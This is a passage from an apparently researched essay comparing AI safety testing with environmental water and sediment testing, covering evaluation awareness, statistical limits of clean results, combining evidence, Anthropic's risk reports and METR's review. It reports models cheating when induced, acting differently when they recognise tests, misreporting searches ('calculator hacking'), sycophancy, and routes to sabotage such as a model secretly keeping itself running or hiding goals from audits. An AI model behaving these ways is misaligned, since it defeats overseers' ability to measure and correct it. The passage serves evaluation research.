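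How much this matters depends on what the test is meant to find out. For a company that wants to know whether its model can be induced to cheat, the 9.1 figure is useful, while the 1.3 figure misses the problem. Neither figure estimates how often the model cheats in ordinary use. Anthropic has warned since Petri's first release that Petri scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, although comparisons between models are generally informative.

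Slater and colleagues' data on sycophancy partly support that. Without extra material, both auditors rated DeepSeek V4 Flash more sycophantic than Grok 4.5, one by 5.7 to 3.4 and the other by 7.4 to 2.4. With the codebase, GPT-5.6 Sol rated Grok slightly more sycophantic, though that reversal could be due to chance.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared traditional tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with real ChatGPT conversations.

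| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the transcript and asked, calls it a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning says that its alignment is being tested | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every test when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question, but it mentioned being tested much less often without being asked. Counting only what a model writes may miss tests that it recognises but doesn't mention.

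Anthropic's latest measurement tries to include unspoken awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it. A high score means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 got a high score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

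cheema's complaint is that Anthropic does not estimate how these choices changed, or even in which direction. This is a serious gap, because a model that behaved better when it suspected a test would make the results too favourable, while one that played along with a far-fetched story might make them too harsh.

Evaluators have already set aside results because models showed awareness of being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model so often said they were tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model for the same reason.

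### Does awareness change behaviour?

Telling a model whether it is being tested can change its answers, at least in models designed to study this effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one such model, whose answers contained a marker more often when it was told that it was in a test. Telling it that it was not in a test almost eliminated the marker. Because the model was built to study the effect, these results do not show how strong the effect is in ordinary models.

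For ordinary models, researchers can make the tests more realistic and see what changes. When Anthropic revised Petri's scenarios and filtered out implausible ones, the rate at which Claude models voiced awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave auditors real system prompts, tools and codebases. The share of comparisons in which the audits passed as realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often models cheated did not change significantly.

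These results are mildly reassuring, but the models may still have been aware enough of being tested to change their behaviour, especially if they didn't voice that awareness. Realism also changes the task. In the revised Petri scenarios, some models acted less often without being asked, and Anthropic found that they had often missed temptations that were now harder to notice. A codebase similarly reduced cheating in Slater and colleagues' study. This may be because the model behaved better in a realistic setting, or because the auditor had less freedom to invent a tempting one.

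Awareness of being tested could also make models look worse than they are. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models may misbehave in tests to give researchers the behaviour they seem to want. In support, it reports that models trained to be more sycophantic became better at spotting signs of a test.

To test whether evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour, researchers have altered its activations so that it no longer treats the situation as a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that this change may also affect the part of the model that governs refusals. If the model then complies with more harmful requests, the reason may be weakened refusal rather than reduced awareness.

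### Do test results predict behaviour after release?

Williams and colleagues start from real conversations, which avoids most of the clues that give a test away. They take a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 treated these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

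Here are four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The team compared its forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of them (92%) and the usual tests for seven (54%). Three of the six errors from the usual tests were for extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the tests predicted no change.

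However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulations were right 20 times and the usual tests 16 times, a much smaller advantage. Simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did better still. The team had registered the hypothesis that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat this assumption, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). Many rates hardly changed, as with harassment in the table, and the simulation added errors of its own.

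The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI says it has partly fixed. The method's best success involved the same behaviour, which the team's automated audit detected when they simulated the earlier release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. The audit was retrospective, but it is a rare positive control using a behaviour that arose naturally.

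The same grader produced both the forecasts and the rates after release, so any misbehaviour it consistently overlooks would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its grader's findings. This is useful, but treating those findings as a measure of actual misbehaviour requires separate evidence that the grader is right.

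Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's private data.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose that a model goes through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n trials,

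(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3%, so the clean result is compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, evaluators would need about three million clean trials.

Even this bound holds only under generous assumptions, including that the trials are independent. The scenarios that Anthropic withheld for Claude Haiku 4.5 were many similar variants of three basic stories. If all variants of a story always turned out the same way, 1,000 scenarios would amount to three trials, and the upper bound would be 63%.

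The calculation also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.5%.

Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. If a model can recognise 98.9% of 1,000 tests, only 11 remain that it would mistake for real use. In the worst case, where its behaviour in tests it can recognise is no evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, 11 clean results only put an upper bound of 24% on its failure rate.

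Replaying real conversations makes the trials more representative, but it can still miss very rare failures. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculate that this rules out only kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit catches anything that appears ten times in the sample. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Testing a larger share of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the imbalance could help, but not if the danger comes from a new ability that no past conversation required.

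### Trials across laboratories

AI evaluators have begun to use planted behaviours and clean models when they develop a test. Toxicologists include positive controls and blanks each time they run a test, but AI evaluators seldom seem to include their equivalents each time they audit a new model. The US trial of wastewater tests involved 56 laboratories, but similar trials for AI, in which independent laboratories apply one protocol to the same models, appear to be rare.

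Slater and colleagues come fairly close to an independent replication. They ran five cheating scenarios from Anthropic's work on realistic codebases word for word, with their own choice of models, and scored the results with both teams' graders. With their own graders, a codebase clearly reduced cheating for three of the four pairs of auditor and tested model. With Anthropic's grader, which gives only a yes or a no, the results pointed the same way but were not significant. Benchmark records had sharply raised the scores in Slater and colleagues' own scenarios, but in Anthropic's scenarios that effect disappeared with Slater and colleagues' graders. A single laboratory repeating its own test would probably not have discovered this.

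Other examples are looser. Anthropic and OpenAI collaborated on alignment testing in 2025, and Anthropic says Petri can approximately recreate the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But when each group uses its own methods, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the scenarios, the auditor or the grader.

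A proper trial would be easier to arrange for AI than for water in one respect, because wastewater changes in transit, while every laboratory can download an identical copy of an open model. The AuditBench models are already public, and an organiser could mix them with clean ones under coded names. Petri, a shared testing tool, also has a maintainer that is not an AI developer, since Anthropic handed it to the non-profit Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

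## How are targeted and whole-system results combined in a risk assessment?

Even well-validated tests can give conflicting results. A river may meet every chemical standard while its water kills fish embryos, and a model may do well on its benchmarks but badly in an open-ended audit. Assessors then have to decide how much weight to give each result. Environmental regulators have fixed rules and published guidance for this, while AI developers rely mostly on judgement.

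### When one failure is enough

Under the simplest rule, known as "one out, all out", one failed test means the whole assessment fails. The European Water Framework Directive of 2000 applies this rule to rivers and lakes. A river or lake has good chemical status only if every listed pollutant stays within its limit. The worst-scoring part of the ecological assessment determines its ecological status, and its overall status is the worse of its chemical and ecological status.

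Under the rule, a low copper reading cannot offset a high pesticide reading, but the chance of a false failure rises with the number of substances tested. Before its 2026 revision, the European Union list had 45 priority substances and eight other pollutants. If each measurement had a 1% chance of wrongly exceeding its limit, and the errors were independent, a clean river would have a 41% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.99⁵³).

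The rule also hides progress. In 2021, only 38% of the EU's surface water bodies had good chemical status, and old, widespread contamination with mercury and similar pollutants masked some of the improvement in other pollutants. A region could remove ten pollutants from a river without changing its status. Good status also covers only the pollutants on the list.

AI companies sometimes apply a similar rule. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to beginners developing biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one such trial, in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, 2.53 times the 25% scored by people with only the internet.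 Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times, or a score of 70%, which is within the result's reported 13-point margin of error. The company applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. This seems right when missing a danger would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard.

### Adding the results up

Another option is to divide each bioassay response by its trigger value and add up the quotients for each site. De Baat, Van der Oost and colleagues (2020) did this for 14 Dutch streams and ditches in *Advancements in effect-based surface water quality assessment*. They left absorbent samplers in the water for up to six weeks and tested the extracts in 20 bioassays.

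| Type of site | Number of sites | Range of totals |
|---|---|---|
| No known source of pollution | 5 | 4.3 to 10.9 |
| Among flower-bulb fields | 5 | 11.3 to 27.2 |
| Receiving treated sewage | 4 | 12.8 to 47.7 |

The totals narrowly separated the cleaner sites from the others. But a total of 10 could mean that one assay was at nearly ten times its trigger value, which calls for an investigation, or that all 20 assays were at half, with none above its trigger value.

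Adding the quotients also gives some effects more weight than others. The team tested water fleas, algae and luminous bacteria on three kinds of extract each, so harm to water fleas is counted three times in the total and estrogenic activity only once. These weights follow from the number of extracts tested, though there may be good reasons to count harm to a whole animal more heavily.

### Chemistry, toxicity tests and field surveys

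In the sediment quality triad, assessors keep the results separate and interpret the pattern they form. Edward Long and Peter Chapman proposed it in 1985, using data from Puget Sound. At each site, chemists measure pollutants in the mud, toxicologists expose animals to it in a laboratory, and biologists survey the animals that live there.

| High pollutant levels | Toxic in the laboratory | Fewer or different animals at the site | Usual interpretation |
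|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pollution is probably harming the animals |
| No | No | No | Pollution is probably doing no harm |
| Yes | No | No | The pollutants are present in a form that animals don't absorb |
| No | Yes | No | An unmeasured chemical could cause harm |
| No | No | Yes | Something else is responsible, such as low oxygen or dredging |
| Yes | Yes | No | The pollutants are toxic, but the animals at the site haven't visibly changed |
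| No | Yes | Yes | An unmeasured chemical is probably harming the animals |
| Yes | No | Yes | Something other than the pollutants may be responsible, or the laboratory test missed a slow effect |

The salmon deaths around Seattle fit the second-last pattern. Under the "one out, all out" rule, seven of the eight patterns, including this one, would simply count as failures, whereas the triad suggests a different next step for most of them.

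The triad still requires a yes or no for each measurement, so a site just under a limit gets the same result as a pristine one. It also needs a comparison site with similar mud and depth, because animal communities differ for many natural reasons. A field survey can detect damage only after it has happened. The nearest equivalent to a field survey for AI is monitoring and incident reports after release, which are useful for sycophancy but come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

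### Weight of evidence

Assessors often have more than three lines of evidence, and some are much better than others. In a weight-of-evidence assessment, they judge each line before combining them. The European Food Safety Authority's 2017 guidance describes three steps: assembling, weighing, and integrating the evidence. Assessors consider how reliable each piece is, how relevant it is to the question, and how consistent the pieces are with each other. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2016 guidance for ecological assessments uses similar steps, and suggests marking each piece with plus or minus signs to show how strongly it supports or weakens a hypothesis.

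The more relevant test is often the less reliable one. For a company choosing a coding agent, the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified give nearly the same result each time but miss much of what makes a patch acceptable. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR judged something closer to what the company needs, but less consistently. A sensible assessor would use both, and give the maintainers' judgments more weight when deciding whether the agent's work is ready to use.

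The method depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. Two competent people can weigh the same studies differently, and someone who already knows the results may rate a study as less reliable because its result is inconvenient. Setting the criteria in advance reduces this problem. Double counting is harder to avoid, because five studies that used the same data look like five independent pieces of evidence.

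### Putting numbers on a conflict

Numerical updating makes the weight given to each result explicit. The assessor starts with a prior, the probability of a dangerous property before seeing any results, and adjusts it after each result using that test's known error rates.

Imagine 10,000 AI systems, of which 1,000 (10%) have a dangerous property. A targeted test, such as a probe, has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. A whole-system test, such as an open-ended audit, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If the tests make their errors independently, the results would be:

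| Targeted test | Whole-system test | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 420 | 45 | 90% |
| Positive | Negative | 180 | 405 | 31% |
| Negative | Positive | 280 | 855 | 25% |
| Negative | Negative | 120 | 7,695 | 1.5% |

For example, the targeted test misses 400 of the 1,000 dangerous systems, and the whole-system test catches 70% of those, or 280. The same calculation is shorter with odds:

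new odds = prior odds × (first likelihood ratio) × (second likelihood ratio)

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result for a dangerous system divided by its probability for a safe one. A negative targeted result has a ratio of 0.4/0.95, or 0.42, and a positive whole-system result has a ratio of 0.7/0.1, or 7. If the odds that a system is dangerous start at 1 to 9, multiplying them by both ratios gives odds of 0.33 to 1, which is a probability of 25%.

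**When both results are positive**, the case for acting is strong, although a single fault can cause both. A toxic solvent left in an extract could affect both the chemical analysis and the bioassay, and a scenario that tells a model to play a villain could produce positive results in both a lie probe and an audit.

**When the targeted test is positive and the whole-system test is negative**, a pollutant in water may be in a form that animals don't absorb, or it may act in a way that the bioassay doesn't cover. An AI model may have knowledge that people fail to use, as in the laboratory uplift trial, or the audit may have failed to bring out a real ability. In the example, danger is more likely with this conflict than with the opposite one because the targeted test gives fewer false alarms.

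When the targeted test is negative but the whole-system test is positive, the water may contain a chemical that wasn't on the target list, or the model may misbehave in a way that no benchmark designer considered. In the example, the probability of a real problem has risen from 10% to 25%. A false alarm is still three times as likely, but the negative targeted result doesn't cancel the positive whole-system one. The next step is to look for the cause, by effect-directed analysis of the water or by reading the model's logs.

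If **both tests are negative**, the probability that the system is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.5%. This figure holds only if the tests make independent errors. If the second test only repeated the first, it would add nothing, and the probability would be 4.5%, because the targeted test alone would pass 400 dangerous systems and 8,550 safe ones.

For the systems in the table, a "one out, all out" rule, which fails a system if either test is positive, would fail 2,185 systems. It would catch 88% of the dangerous systems, but only 40% of the systems it failed would be dangerous. If a system failed only when both tests were positive, 90% of the failed systems would be dangerous, but the rule would miss 58% of the dangerous systems.

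The prior matters just as much. A negative targeted result with a positive whole-system result multiplies the odds by about 2.9, which raises a prior of 1% to 2.9% and a prior of 30% to 56%. An assessor can use this arithmetic to see which assumptions matter, but has to get the assumptions themselves from elsewhere. Regulators can base a prior for river pollutants on decades of monitoring, but nobody has a comparable record for a hidden objective in a new kind of model, and the sensitivities come mostly from planted behaviours.

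### Shared blind spots

Adding more tests of the same kind may hardly help. Suppose that each test catches 70% of dangerous systems and never gives a false alarm. In one case, the tests' misses are independent of each other. In the other, every test misses the same one in five dangerous systems, perhaps because those systems recognise the tests, and each test catches seven in eight of the rest. Each test catches 70% overall in both cases, so nobody could tell from a single test's error rate which case applies.

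If s is the share of dangerous systems that no test can detect, and m is the chance that one test misses any of the others, the chance that a dangerous system passes n tests is

s + (1 − s)mⁿ

From a prior of 10%, the probability that a system is dangerous after passing every test is:

| Tests passed | Independent misses | One in five dangerous systems invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
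| 2 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.2% |
| 10 | Under 0.0001% | 2.2% |

When the tests share a blind spot, the last eight barely reduce the probability. Adding a single test of a different kind that caught half of the systems invisible to the original tests would cut it to 1.1%, which no number of the original tests could do.

A targeted test and a whole-system test can miss the same things even though they look very different. On the Elbe, the chemical analysis and the bioassays both missed any substance that the cartridges did not retain. Similarly, behavioural tests and a probe would both miss the Bird Labs model's hidden goal if the auditor tried only the free plan.

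An assessor can look for shared blind spots by asking what would make all the tests fail together. Running several tests on the same planted positive controls also helps, because it shows whether the tests miss the same cases, which can't be determined from each test's sensitivity alone.

### From five findings to "very low"

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was the first under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. One of the four kinds of risk it covers is that AI could automate research so fully that progress becomes dangerously fast. Anthropic judged this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and listed five pieces of evidence.

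| Evidence | Finding for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought it likely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
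| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady for a year, with low confidence |

The first three are targeted measurements. The survey is closer to a whole-system result, because the staff had used the model in their own work and could notice problems that no benchmark covered. They reported that it couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks and didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities. They estimated that it raised productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

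The first internal set of tasks was too easy, and the model had passed the threshold on the second. Passing did not prove that the model could replace a researcher, since the threshold was only meant to rule that out and the designer of the tasks had set it by judgement. But the two sets could no longer rule out the danger, so the conclusion rested mainly on the survey. Anthropic did not assign weights to the five findings or explain what would have changed the conclusion.

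### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), conducted at Anthropic's invitation, identifies the survey as the main evidence and finds several problems with it.

The most serious problem is the choice of answers. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, they would have given the same answer as if they had thought there was none, so a unanimous result was compatible with a high risk.

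The result was also not unanimous at first. Five of the 16 chose a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company put strong pressure on them. However, following up only the answers that suggested higher risk could correct overestimates of risk but miss underestimates. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short.

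The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher level of risk, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was already sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects programmers, because of its own trials on the question.

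METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. It said that progress could speed up dangerously well before full automation, for example if AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the general direction. Better survey data would not answer this objection, because the survey asked about replacing a researcher.

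In Bayesian terms, METR's objection is that the survey's likelihood ratio was close to 1, because staff might well have given the same answers about a somewhat more dangerous model.

Despite all this, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a risky field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The record of public use served as a field survey alongside the laboratory results, and it helped settle the matter. This worked for a model that turned out not to be dangerous in this way, but the review began in March and appeared in May, after months of public use in which a dangerous model could have done harm.

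Readers have to trust both organisations to some extent. Anthropic gave METR unpublished information, including details of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, and this information lowered METR's estimate of the risk. Anthropic also had the power to block publication of the review. It allowed publication and removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to limit that power to redacting sensitive information.

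METR's point about acceleration became more important later in the year. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, although not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR concluded in November, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data, that the report's public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

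The size of the disagreement is hard to judge. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimates October's pace at about twice that of a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is just under the August figure of two, but METR's range extends well above two, and the two comparisons have different starting points. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so nobody else can weigh it.

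### Eight routes to sabotage

Anthropic was more explicit about weighting when it assessed the risk that a model might sabotage the organisations using it. The company also published this assessment separately and gave METR (2026) an unredacted version to review. The assessment describes eight ways in which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. For each, Anthropic rates the factors that reduce the risk as strong, moderate or weak.

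For all eight routes, Anthropic lists the factor that the model probably has no tendency to attempt sabotage, rating it strong in three cases and moderate in five. It rates monitoring and related safeguards moderate in five cases and weak in three. These labels are a clear improvement on an unweighted list, because a critic can dispute a particular one, but there is no rule for combining them. For a model that secretly keeps itself running inside the company, Anthropic lists one moderate factor, one weak one and no strong ones. It still includes this route in an overall rating of "very low but not negligible".

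The eight routes also share much of their evidence. Anthropic's confidence that the model lacks dangerous goals comes largely from one alignment assessment, which combined simulated scenarios, examination of the model's internals, early use by staff and customers, and outside tests. If that assessment missed a dangerous goal, the main protection on all eight routes would weaken. Anthropic acknowledges that a large change in any of its main findings could substantially increase the risk.

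The company therefore also argues that the model couldn't hide a dangerous goal from such an assessment. This argument rightly addresses the test's sensitivity, but it relies partly on the model's limited ability to carry out complicated plans without obvious mistakes, so it weakens as models improve.

Anthropic also considered whether training had given the model an incentive to seek power. It had the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate each training environment for this from 0 to 100. Apart from a few cases where the rating failed, none scored above 18. This method can check a very large amount of material quickly, but closely related models may overlook the same things, so it is less independent than a check by people or another company's model.

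Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, was not meant to test alignment, but it revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have predicted from its main alignment assessment. The finding was too minor to change the conclusion, though it suggests that the assessment did not cover every kind of situation that matters. Anthropic therefore assumes that the model may misbehave in rare, untested situations, and relies on its safeguards to limit the damage.

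### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer starts from the conclusion it needs to support and works back to the evidence. Suppose a company wants to let its staff use a new coding agent. The main claim might be that the agent is safe enough for work on internal software. That claim would rest on narrower ones, such as that the agent can't reach critical systems, that it doesn't tend to misbehave, and that monitors would catch serious misbehaviour in time. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence. A test of the network restrictions supports the first, audits and probes support the second, and planted attacks support the third.

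This structure shows which claim each result supports, so a good benchmark score can't make up for a missing test of the monitors. It also shows whether the argument needs every claim to be true or only one. If each of the three claims has an independent 95% chance of being true, an argument that needs all of them holds with a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%. If any one of them is enough to prevent harm, the argument fails only when all three are false, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The second figure is far more vulnerable to shared blind spots, since a model that recognises a test might both pass the audits and avoid the planted attacks that test the monitors.

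OpenAI introduced safety cases, which it describes as evidence-based arguments for safety, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The first review is a useful change because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. But a safety case doesn't determine how strong the evidence has to be, and the developer writing it usually hopes to proceed with using or releasing the model. A reviewer has to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

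OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets out who decides on safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends their level and type, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board provides oversight. The framework divides responsibility clearly but leaves the people involved to decide how to weigh benchmark results against those of a red-team exercise. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces risks covered by European and Californian law, including some risks from models in internal use.

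### What the European code requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to run evaluations suited to the model and the risk, using methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations. These evaluations must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's abilities and emergent properties, so a fixed set of questions alone isn't enough.

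The code does not specify how much open-ended testing is enough or what to do when its results conflict with a benchmark. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the estimate as a number, a score or a description. They must also define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and the final estimate must stay below that level. The code largely leaves developers to decide how to derive the estimate from the test results.

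Better reporting would let outsiders follow how developers get from test results to a conclusion about risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. Developers would state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, connect their conclusions to the evidence, and say what would prove those conclusions wrong and whether they had registered this beforehand. They would also report how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

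Anthropic's research-automation assessment would meet some of these conditions. It gives a threshold for the second set of research tasks and links the conclusion to a list of evidence, but it does not give a score or survey result that would have led Anthropic to a different conclusion. Reporting standards make it harder to change the meaning of a threshold after a model has passed it. But they don't make a weak test stronger, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge of their own standard, which concerns only the quality of the reporting.

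### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Some researchers have tried to convert benchmark results into probabilities of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray et al., 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts used Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from hacking competitions, to estimate probabilities in a model of cyber risk. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, an expert can consider what an attacker could do with an AI system that solves tasks up to a given level. The researchers found the approach promising but in need of improvement.

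As an invented example of such an estimate, suppose that 100 criminal groups attempt a certain attack each year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is 100 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $10 million a year. Experts look at a model's benchmark results and estimate that 8% of attempts would succeed with its help. The expected loss rises to $16 million a year, so the model adds $6 million.

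The benchmark helps estimate only one of the three numbers, the success rate. The model might also attract more groups or make each attack more damaging, and better defences could offset either effect. If the experts' estimates of the success rate range from 5% to 15%, the added loss is between zero and $20 million, even though they all agree on the benchmark score.

Expert estimates can themselves be wrong. Before the laboratory uplift trial, virologists greatly overestimated how many people with AI would finish the core tasks. That was one forecast about one unusual task, so it can't be used to correct expert estimates in general. But an uplift trial can replace an expert's guess at the success rate with a measured rate, at least for tasks that researchers can safely let people attempt. Estimating the other two numbers would still require evidence about attackers and victims, which no test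 of the model can provide.

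## When is a whole-system test worth its cost?

The laboratory uplift trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. By the time the results came out, newer models had already replaced the ones it tested. Whether such a test is worth the money depends mostly on what someone would do differently after seeing the result.

### The decision rule

A test is worth running if at least one of its possible results would change a decision, and if the expected gain from deciding better exceeds the cost of the test and of waiting for it. Economists call this gain the value of information. EPA (2023) sets out the calculation in a few steps. Let A be the expected cost of deciding now, B the expected cost of deciding after the test, including any harm from the delay, and D the price of the test. Then

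net benefit = (A − B) − D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is about to release a model and thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous ability. Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would do $100 million of harm on average. The safeguards would prevent the harm but cost $15 million, whether or not the model is dangerous. Without a test, the company would release the model without the safeguards, because the expected harm is $10 million, which is less than the safeguards cost.

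An uplift trial would flag 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones.

| Trial result | How often | Chance the model is dangerous | Expected harm without safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16% | 44% | $43.8 million | Add safeguards ($15 million) |
| Negative | 84% | 3.6% | $3.6 million | Release without them |

The expected cost with the trial is 0.16 × 15 + 0.84 × 3.57, or $5.4 million, so the trial saves $4.6 million before its own costs. If the trial costs $2 million and each month of delay costs another $1 million, it is worth running only if it takes less than about two and a half months. A perfect test could save at most $8.5 million, because the company would still have to pay for safeguards 10% of the time.

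The same trial would be worthless if the company started from a 1% chance of danger. A positive result would raise the chance to 6.6%, and the expected harm of $6.6 million would still be less than the cost of the safeguards. It would also be worthless at 50%, because the company would add the safeguards even after a negative result. With these error rates, the trial can change the decision only if the initial chance is between about 2.5% and 35%.

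High stakes don't necessarily make a test more valuable. If the harm were $10 billion, the company should add the safeguards whatever the trial found. Developers may have been in roughly this position in 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions against biological misuse that year without waiting for the results of the laboratory trial.

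### The price of waiting

Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, worked out the possible losses from delay by comparing two hypothetical tests of a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. Its toxicity is initially uncertain by a factor of ten million. The fast test narrows this to a factor of 10,000 and the slow one to a factor of 100. In the case below, the regulator acts only when it is confident that the risk exceeds a set limit.

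| | Fast test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Time to a result | 1 year | 5 years |
| Value if the result came at once | $31.4 billion | $36.7 billion |
| Loss from waiting | $2.6 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Value after the delay | $28.9 billion | $23.1 billion |

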